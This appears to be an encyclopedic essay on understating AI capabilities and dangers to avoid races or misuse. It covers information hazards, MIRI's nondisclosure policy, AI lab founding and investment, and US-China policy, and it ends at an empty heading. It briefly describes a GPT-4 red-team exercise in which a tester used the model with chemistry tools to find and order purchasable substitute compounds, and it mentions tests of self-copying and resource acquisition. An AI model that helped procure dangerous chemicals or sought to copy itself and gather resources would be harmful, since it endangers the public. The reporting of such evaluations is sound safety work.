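# Understating AI capabilities and dangers to avoid fueling races or attracting bad actors

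## What understating AI means and why anyone would do it

Understating AI means conveying less capability, or less danger, than one believes an AI system has. Companies and researchers do it for various reasons, but some people do it on principle because they think AI is powerful and dangerous. They fear that saying so vividly will attract investment, push countries to compete and show malicious people which capabilities to seek. Others who are just as worried think that keeping quiet leaves the public and governments unprepared.

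The choice comes up in ordinary testing. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside experts to look for dangerous uses. One of them connected the model to a set of chemistry tools (a literature search, a molecule database, and a check on what suppliers sell) and used it to find substitutes for a given compound that could be bought. The tester then ordered one, and although the supplier required a university or laboratory address, the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI then had to decide what to tell the public. It described the episode in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using a leukemia drug as the example, and said that the same steps could turn up alternatives to dangerous compounds.

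### Ways of saying less

OpenAI could have revealed less. It could have left the episode out, or written only that language models raise some questions for chemical safety, which is true but tells the reader almost nothing. It could have expressed more doubt than it had, writing that a future model might conceivably help someone shop for chemicals when its own tester had just used a model to do so. Or it could have denied finding anything.

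A denial of this sort is a lie. Excessive hedging also deceives, though more about how sure the speaker is than about the model. Vagueness is harder to judge. It deceives when the speaker chooses a vague phrase expecting people to conclude that there is little to worry about, and otherwise it is just uninformative. Silence is the easiest to defend, since it usually leaves people's beliefs unchanged. But readers of a safety report assume that it covers the worst things the testers found, so a company that leaves out the worst finding misleads them even if everything in the report is true.

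Nobody really knows how common this is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, complained in its 2024 communications strategy that many people at other organizations agree with it in private but give a watered-down version in public. That is one group's account of what its peers think, so it deserves some caution. In that account, people water down their views to look reasonable and build coalitions, and they may not be worried about starting a race at all.

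### Capability claims and danger claims

A capability claim is about what an AI system can do or soon will do, and a danger claim is about the harm it could cause. Someone who wants to warn people about AI without advertising it would prefer to make only danger claims, but usually can't avoid making capability claims too.

OpenAI's testers, for instance, gave GPT-4 and ordinary search engines questions that a would-be weapon maker might ask. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. That finding describes a danger, but the same time savings would also be a selling point for a research assistant. The testers also found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially when working with a human editor, an ability that would also appeal to advertising agencies.

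Some dangers are exceptions because they come from incompetence. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 convincingly makes up facts, which is unlikely to make a rival speed up its research. A warning can also describe a system's limits. The same testers found GPT-4 poor at turning software flaws into working attacks, and ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. But the warnings people have considered toning down concern dangers like new weapons or humans losing control of AI systems, and a system has to be very good at something to cause either.

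### Information hazards

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, where the information may cause harm or help someone else to cause it. Bostrom listed more than thirty types. Four of them matter for AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
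- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The thought of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something, even something already public. If defenders talk mainly about attacks with viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are worth looking into.
- A signaling hazard comes from what a statement gives away about the person making it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves.

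OpenAI kept the data hazard low by choosing a harmless compound, a leukemia drug, for its example, but it still published the idea of using a language model to shop for chemicals. A danger claim can also signal something about whoever makes it. A researcher who worries about seeming unhinged has a selfish reason to tone down the claim, while a company that warns about its own model also tells its rivals how far it has got.

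Attention hazards are probably the most important of the four, because so much of what AI can do is already public. Bostrom argued that it is a mistake to treat further discussion of a public idea as harmless, since it draws more attention to the idea. *Bioinfohazards*, a guide by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish to talking about biological threats, also warned that useful ideas in the hands of smart, well-meaning people can still end in catastrophe if the ideas get enough attention and funding. Its example was the fear about the pace of AI development and investment.

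Bostrom's scheme has two limits. He catalogued harms but deliberately did not ask how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He also restricted the definition of an information hazard to true information, which excludes exaggerated claims about AI, even though an investor who believes such a claim will spend as much as if it were true.

### How a claim could do harm

A race is a competition in which developers or states gain by being first and are tempted to cut safety work to get there. The worry is that investors, executives or government officials will believe a striking claim about what AI can do, then put money into AI companies or start national programs. Research would then go faster and become less careful, because each competitor would have more reason to fear coming second. The acceleration cost of a claim is the harm it does by speeding up AI progress.

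Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI studied what it called "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with strong track records and asked how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect that risk. They predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter communications strategy than the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. OpenAI did not say by how much, and described its forecasting approach as experimental. It also reported, from its own recent launches, that keeping quiet can have limited effect, particularly when the new abilities are accessible to the public. This makes sense, because people who can try a product can see for themselves that it works.

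The worry about misuse has fewer steps: someone makes a claim, a malicious person notices it, and that person makes an attempt. Noticing matters because there are countless ways to do harm and an attacker has to find a good one. How much it matters depends on who the attackers are, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out. A few sophisticated attackers probably know the easy ideas already, or will work them out, so defenders lose little by discussing them. Discussion is riskier when there are a large number of unsophisticated attackers, since many of them would never have found those ideas alone. The paper also mentions that a government's worry seems to have prompted al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. Crawford and colleagues would add careless people to the malicious ones, since someone might hear about a risky line of work, miss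 why others left it alone, and try it.

An attacker who has an idea still needs the means to carry it out. In discussing weapons, OpenAI noted that information is one of several things needed, and that equipment and controlled materials are often hard to get.

People who worry about races have reason to understate different things than people who worry about misuse. Investors respond to broad claims, such as that AI will soon do most office work, and have no use for the details of an attack. Attackers gain little from the broad claims and a lot from the details. So a person who fears only misuse can talk freely about how powerful AI is becoming while keeping methods private, but a person who fears races also has to be careful about broad claims.

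### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI is the clearest case of people acting on such fears. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for an expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all of its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post papers online for free.

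MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and it hoped to replace confused ideas about the subject with clear ones. Soares feared that the clear ideas might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks the possible error in each result, is useful for safety but won't make anybody's computations faster. Probability theory turned out to be central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. If MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing might do harm. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which it would be, and concluded that MIRI should wait, potentially for a very long time.

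Soares also gave other reasons for the policy. He reported that researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and that they said they thought more freely in closed retreats. He also didn't think outsiders would get much from half-finished theory. He conceded that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get feedback, collaborate and raise money, and he expected these drawbacks to be substantial.

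MIRI withheld technical results, but it said openly that it was doing so and continued to warn about AI's dangers. The announcement itself called AGI (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) a likely cause of existential catastrophe. Understatement can range from silence to denial, and this is about the most honest form of it.

The secrecy did not lead to a breakthrough. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still nondisclosed by default. When the policy began, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences of nondisclosure. It hasn't generated much, since there is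 no open version of the project to compare. More outside criticism might have exposed the problems sooner, or the project might have failed anyway.

MIRI has since moved toward speaking up. Its January 2024 strategy put policy and communications ahead of research and called candor "a good default". Its leaders had lost hope of solving alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than they expected. Later that year, MIRI asked people who had kept quiet about AI risk to reconsider. But the funding problem that Soares predicted still comes up. When MIRI raised money in 2025, a commenter objected that donors could hardly judge an organization that had withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee confirmed that it had made its research closed by default years earlier for fear of speeding up superintelligence, but said this was not why it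 publishes no full list of projects and budgets.

AI companies have done something similar. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally doesn't publish research on making AI more capable because it does not want to speed up progress. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A company also has a commercial reason to keep such research from its competitors, so this is weaker evidence of principle than MIRI's policy. Anthropic also still spoke publicly about AI's potential, and the same document opens by suggesting that AI's impact might rival the industrial revolution's and could begin within a decade.

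### Adding it up

The decision about any particular statement comes down to a simple sum:

expected value of speaking = benefit of informing − acceleration cost − misuse cost

Each term should include only the difference the statement makes compared with what would have happened without it. Lewis and colleagues apply this test to biology, where they count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available.

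People sometimes consider what would have happened anyway when judging the harms of disclosure but not the benefits, or the reverse. Suppose a company finds that its model can do something alarming, and a rival is going to announce the same thing in two months. If the company speaks now, it is responsible only for investment arriving two months sooner, and it can take credit only for lawmakers learning two months sooner. One effect may still be larger than the other. If engineers at other companies have already heard the news through gossip and lawmakers have not, publishing mostly informs lawmakers. If the whole field has missed the possibility, publishing may mostly inform competitors.

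Weighing benefits against harms can also help compare different ways of speaking. Leaving instructions that could be misused out of a warning may remove most of the harm from misuse and little of the benefit. A false denial adds another harm, because people who find out will believe less of what the speaker tells them later, which reduces the benefit of every future warning.

When the size of the harm is unclear, researchers have a reason to wait, because they can still publish later but can't take a result back once it is out. But Soares acknowledged, when he defended MIRI's policy, that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely it is that somebody else has found it in the meantime.

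## Whether talk of AI's power drew in money and new developers

People who favor understatement often say that the leading AI companies began when a few people who feared superhuman AI talked about it to rich and ambitious listeners, some of whom decided to build it themselves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who said they took the danger seriously. For *Ego, fear and money* (2023), Metz, Weise and colleagues interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, and concluded that the people who profess the most worry about AI are among the most determined to create it.

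If talk of AI's power drew in money and new developers, then some sincere warnings greatly sped up AI development. But this story usually combines two accusations, that warnings caused the companies to exist and that the companies now use warnings as marketing. Either could be true without the other. Another possible explanation is that investors put in money because of what they saw AI do, and didn't much care what anyone said about it.

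### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI, but hardly any investors were interested. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced him there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who was already warning about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor when he and his venture capital firm put in about $2.25 million.

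Yudkowsky, who warned about AI, did help DeepMind raise money, but it is less clear that his warnings helped. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped putting money in because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of the same history. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky had at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI sooner, so Thiel may have picked up his excitement about AI more than his fear of it.

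Elon Musk's investment fits the accusation much better. About two years after the meeting with Thiel, Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he planned to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. A claim about danger thus led more or less directly to an investment, although it came from a founder courting rich backers, not a critic of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also worried about AI risk, invested too, but only in later rounds. He noted in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

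The big money came from Google. Its co-founder Larry Page became interested in DeepMind after seeing its software play Atari games that it had taught itself, and Google bought the company for $650 million in 2014. Because the founders worried about safety, they insisted on terms that ruled out military use and required an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they made less from the sale by insisting on them.

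### OpenAI

OpenAI is much better documented, because Musk later sued the company and the litigation made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects them. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he sent Musk a plan for a lab that would build the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

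This is probably the strongest evidence that fear of AI led to an AI company. Altman wrote it privately, long before any lawsuit, and in the same year he wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he was trying to recruit Musk, who already worried about AI, so he had a reason to put the idea in those terms.

For a Manhattan Project to make sense, Altman had to fear AI and also believe that nobody could stop it and that he would handle it better than Google. The people who had been warning about AI the longest disagreed with the conclusion. Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares told Altman and Musk before the two started OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, as they recalled years later in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online material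 for their book on superintelligence. A similar warning survives from January 2016, shortly after the launch, when someone whose name the court papers hide emailed Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer and that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime, to which Musk replied, "Yup".

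Musk gives a simpler explanation for OpenAI's founding. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified in April 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. A specieist, in this sense, favors humans over digital life. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The quarrel may have mattered, but the reported dates mean it can't have been the whole reason. Metz and colleagues place the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he and Altman had already agreed on the plan. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would leave two years before anything came of it.

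The emails also show that much of the founders' fear was about who would control AI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because he thought its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. In 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" by either Hassabis or Musk himself. Altman testified in 2026 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

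How risky a warning is depends a lot on whether it leads people to think someone can control superhuman AI. People who think nobody can control it have a reason to want everyone to stop, but people who think a rival will control it have a reason to build it first. Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing that everyone should stop because nobody could control it, while Musk and Altman acted largely on the belief that a rival would.

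Neither man is a neutral witness. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle, and that he now runs a competitor, xAI. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case for that reason, so the court never decided whose account of the founding was right. Musk has said he will appeal.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models, including GPT-3. He disliked the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft because he thought it was making OpenAI too commercial. He and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Altman, and left when they failed. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, which planned to build AI under very tight controls.

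Yudkowsky and Soares say that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. He did it anyway, and took the approach with him when he left.

Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's, were reacting to another developer. In July 2026, Musk said that backing OpenAI had ended up speeding up the race and cited Anthropic's later success as evidence, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He did not mention xAI, which he started in March 2023. The founders of several AI companies have now justified them partly by their distrust of earlier ones.

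### Did warnings cause the companies?

On February 3, 2023, Altman tweeted about Yudkowsky that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky got many of the people at OpenAI interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was far outside respectable conversation, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

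Altman was teasing a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally when the candidates include Hinton, Hassabis and Altman himself. Still, the part about DeepMind's funding matches what journalists have found, and Altman is well placed to say what got him interested in AGI.

The tweet doesn't separate the effect of Yudkowsky's warnings from that of everything else he did. He made a capability claim, that superhuman AI was possible, and a danger claim, that it would probably kill everyone. He also made an introduction. Someone who only wanted to promote AI could have made the same introduction and the same capability claim. Reasoning like Altman's, that AI should be built his way rather than Google's, requires the capability claim and a distrust of Google, and the danger makes it feel more urgent.

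Public understatement also might not have helped. Hassabis alarmed Musk over lunch, and Altman made his pitch by email. Both were private conversations between people whose social circles already treated AGI as a normal topic. To prevent them, people worried about AI would have had to keep the idea of AGI from spreading among themselves and their friends, starting well before 2010, when they could not have known which listener would start a company.

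<br>

### Are the warnings marketing?

A cruder version of the accusation is that chief executives made up AI risk to make their products sound impressive. Katja Grace (2026) replies in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that people were worried before DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) existed. Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, first contacted Yudkowsky about his worries in 2008. In 2009 she stayed with people who shared them and counted about twenty such people in the area south of San Francisco. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

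This settles who invented the idea. It does little to rebut the claim that warnings led to the companies, since Grace shows that the warnings came first. Nor does it rule out that executives now find the idea useful. One of her commenters made this distinction, and said they couldn't immediately deny that companies use AI risk for hype. Another argued that if talk of risk were purely bad for business, few chief executives would engage in it, yet the leaders of all three big labs do. The commenter admitted that this might be a selection effect, since people who expect AI to be a very big deal are more likely both to found AI companies and to worry about AI.

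In 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. Their drafts of its opening promised to benefit humanity and spread AI's power widely, and did not mention extinction. The moral appeal seems to have worked on researchers. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers on the eve of the launch, Altman reported that the new staff were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman also raised their pay by $100,000 each. So concern about AI may have sped up its development by bringing in talented people, even where it brought in no investors.

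Yudkowsky and Soares add that the labs routinely play the danger down. Their example is Altman, who spoke to Congress in 2023 about privacy, disinformation and economic effects, but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. This is decent evidence that he wasn't using extinction as a sales pitch to every audience. But a company could easily want investors to hear about enormous power and lawmakers to hear about manageable problems, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he told investors. Competitors have kept making the accusation, most recently charging Anthropic with "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos Preview.

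The most respectable version of this argument allows that the people warning about AI are sincere. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that the specter of all-powerful AI encourages investment in tech companies and competition between nations. It called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and urged people to talk about the harms AI was already doing. Price and Connelly (2023) quote these passages in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*. On this view an honest warning can raise a company's share price as much as a cynical one, which one can check by looking at how investors behave.

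### Did demonstrations bring the money?

The table lists the main investments alongside what the developers could demonstrate at the time. Most of the figures come from Metz and colleagues, but the figure for the 2015 pledge comes from the founders' emails.

| When | Investment | What the developers had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel and his firm put about $2.25 million into DeepMind | A pitch |
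| 2012 | Google pays $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and two students | Software that recognized objects in pictures |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for $650 million | Software that learned Atari games |
| 2015 | OpenAI's founders pledge $1 billion | A plan and some well-known researchers |
| 2019 | Microsoft puts $1 billion into OpenAI | Game-playing software and the language model GPT-2 |
| By early 2022 | Microsoft adds $2 billion | GPT-3 |
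| 2023 | Amazon puts $4 billion into Anthropic, and Google $2 billion | Working language models, after ChatGPT's success |

Before AI developers had results to show, they attracted either small sums or pledges that weren't firm. The $1 billion pledged to OpenAI was of the second kind. Musk suggested the figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he said he would cover whatever others didn't. By Roytburg's account, he donated at least $38 million before leaving in 2018.

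Hinton's case is especially useful because it involved no warnings about AI. In the fall of 2012, he and his students published a paper showing that their neural network could recognize objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join. Hinton then organized an auction in which Baidu, Google, Microsoft and, briefly, DeepMind bid against each other, and he stopped it at $44 million while the price was still climbing. The auction also helped convince Hassabis that DeepMind couldn't stay independent.

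Many of the biggest spenders on AI did not fear it. Page expected a digital utopia. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of dangerous AI were "farfetched". Around the same time, Facebook was offering one researcher about $1.25 million a year, according to Brockman's notes on the job market.

OpenAI's founders understood that results would help them raise money. In a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Sutskever wrote that the company's funding needs would grow in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results". He believed that AGI could eventually be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. A month later, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event," meaning the trigger for becoming a for-profit company. Altman later testified that the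 change was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Bill Gates's response to OpenAI comes close to a test of whether talk of AI's power drew in money. In early 2022 he told Altman and Brockman over dinner that he doubted large language models could work, and that he would stay skeptical until one could do something like pass an advanced high school biology exam. They came back in August with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Microsoft's chief executive attended the demonstration, and by October the company was adding the technology to its online services. The demonstration gave Gates the kind of evidence he wanted, but it can't explain the $3 billion Microsoft had already invested by then.

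OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google rushed out its own chatbot, and three months after ChatGPT's release, Google's stock was down 11 percent. Musk testified that he asked Altman in late 2022 about a $10 billion investment by Microsoft, more than three times what Microsoft had put in before. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in December 2023 and at $852 billion by April 2026, according to AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026). A valuation isn't the amount invested, but the tenfold rise gives some idea of the scale of investment.

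So funding has mostly followed products. The years after ChatGPT are harder to interpret, though, because warnings became much louder at the same time and often concerned the same products. Some investors may have taken the warnings as confirmation that these products were only the beginning. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay about the coming of superintelligence and then started an investment fund, so some investors do listen to this kind of argument. But the $10 billion deal was under discussion before most of those warnings, and before *Nature* complained about them.

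### What would show that warnings made a difference

This evidence doesn't show how much sooner AI arrived because people warned about it. Small early sums could have mattered more than large later ones. If DeepMind had never raised its $2.25 million, it might not have built AlphaGo or become the Google lab that Musk feared, and OpenAI might never have been founded.

Good evidence would be, for example, a memo from the time in which an investor gave a warning about AI as the reason for making a deal they had been about to turn down. A comparison of similar investors who had and hadn't heard the warnings would also help, as would an experiment in which some investors read a description of a model's abilities and others read the same description with a warning attached. No study of this kind about the founding of these companies seems to have been published. The available evidence consists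 of Altman's 2015 email, which is good evidence of motive, and recollections from people who by then were famous, were feuding, or were testifying under oath.

By late 2012, four organizations were bidding for Hinton's group, and Thiel had decided that AI was too mainstream. At a rough guess, then, even without Yudkowsky's introduction in 2010, a team as strong as DeepMind's under Hassabis could probably have raised money two or three years later because of Hinton's results. That would still have been a real delay, and it might have changed who ended up in charge.

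OpenAI's effect is harder to judge. Google had the researchers, computers and money, but OpenAI released a chatbot to the public and made Google hurry. Without a rival, Google might have moved more slowly for years. But the researchers who built OpenAI were already getting huge offers from Google and Facebook, and would presumably have kept working on AI somewhere. A new company can also take money away from others. Willison (2026) quotes an email from the trial in which Altman wrote to OpenAI's board in October 2022 about a move that he thought would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". If he was right, some of what a leading company does to get ahead doesn't add to the total money and effort going into AI.

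Whatever effect warnings about AI's power had in 2010 or 2015, similar warnings probably have less today. Thiel and Musk heard about superhuman AI when almost nobody was funding it, so one conversation could bring in a new investor. The largest technology companies are now already spending on it, and the researcher Paul Christiano has argued that additional excitement therefore has less effect.

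## How claims about AI's power intensify competition between countries

Governments hear the same claims about AI as investors but can respond in ways investors can't, such as banning exports, funding weapons or dropping safety rules. The most worrying claim here is that the first country to build superhuman AI will permanently dominate all the others. Strategists call this dominance a "decisive strategic advantage".

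A government that races for such an advantage has to believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, that the country that builds it will be able to control it, and that a rival is trying to build it first. People who warn about AI usually argue only for the first belief. Many of them say that nobody could control superhuman AI, and few claim to know what China is planning. How much their warnings contributed to the rivalry between the United States and China therefore depends partly on where officials got the other two beliefs.

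### How the race became American policy

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used these fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Defense contractors used the same threat to argue for military spending. These arguments could convince people who didn't believe in superhuman AI.

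Sam Altman made a much stronger claim in private. From 2017 on, he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarizes New Yorker reporting. One official who looked into the claim concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project (also reported in Kanchwala 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). In 2015, Altman had pitched OpenAI itself to Musk as a Manhattan Project.

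The officials seem to have handled this well. They asked for a source and checked, and OpenAI's next big investment came from Microsoft. But intelligence agencies can check whether a secret project exists much more easily than whether a future technology will let one country dominate the world.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission had also seen value in official talks with China and Russia about AI safety and nuclear command, but a 2019 Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that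 this part of its work was getting too little attention.

In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The people behind the controls included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Transformer links them to a Washington think tank that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer has no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general worry about people misusing advanced AI turned into a worry that China would misuse it or reach AGI first.

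In this case, people who feared AI helped bring about a policy of competition. Arguments about AI probably influenced the decision, since the administration announced the chip controls the month before ChatGPT came out, whereas investors mostly waited for products. But the administration also had ordinary military reasons for restricting chips, and Transformer attributes the policy only partly to concern about AGI.

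After ChatGPT's release, officials talked about AGI much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued at length for racing. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize AGI's importance, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. According to Transformer, it manages more than $1.5 billion.

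Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. People in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), but the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essay. He may have influenced the commission, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

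President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan, whose first line describes the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centers, discourage state AI laws and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy AI faster.

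The race continued even though several officials in this administration did not expect AGI soon, which was supposed to be the reason for racing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He and his colleagues hoped to win by getting the world to use American technology, and the administration went on to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

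Claims about AI's power returned in 2026. In an interview covered in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), State Department official Jacob Helberg said that brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were meant to protect infrastructure. In November the Commerce Department restricted the remote access to advanced AI chips that had let Chinese companies rent computing power they could not buy. The web address of its announcement, linked in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), includes the words "American super intelligence". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) treats recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as central to the debate over what to restrict next.

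### How China responds

China's government has also proposed export controls. Its October 16, 2026 proposal covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A month later, days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump, China's commerce ministry vowed countermeasures if the United States enforced the remote-access rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a snowball effect, in which China looks harder for leverage, possibly including over Taiwan, as the United States does more to hold back Chinese AI.

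This is good evidence that one country's restrictions provoke restrictions from another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of claims about AI's power, because any government would object to losing access to chips, whatever the stated reason. It is also unclear whether the restrictions slowed AI down overall. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

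Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes harm to the people American safety advocates would most want to help.

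Calls for caution can also look like attempts to hold a rival back. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (September 2026) cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and seems to have taken the story from the Chinese state-run Global Times, so the article is better evidence of official messaging than of Chinese leaders' private views. Still, an American who warns that AI is too dangerous to rush can't assume that people in Beijing will believe the warning is sincere.

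### The argument that the race is a fiction

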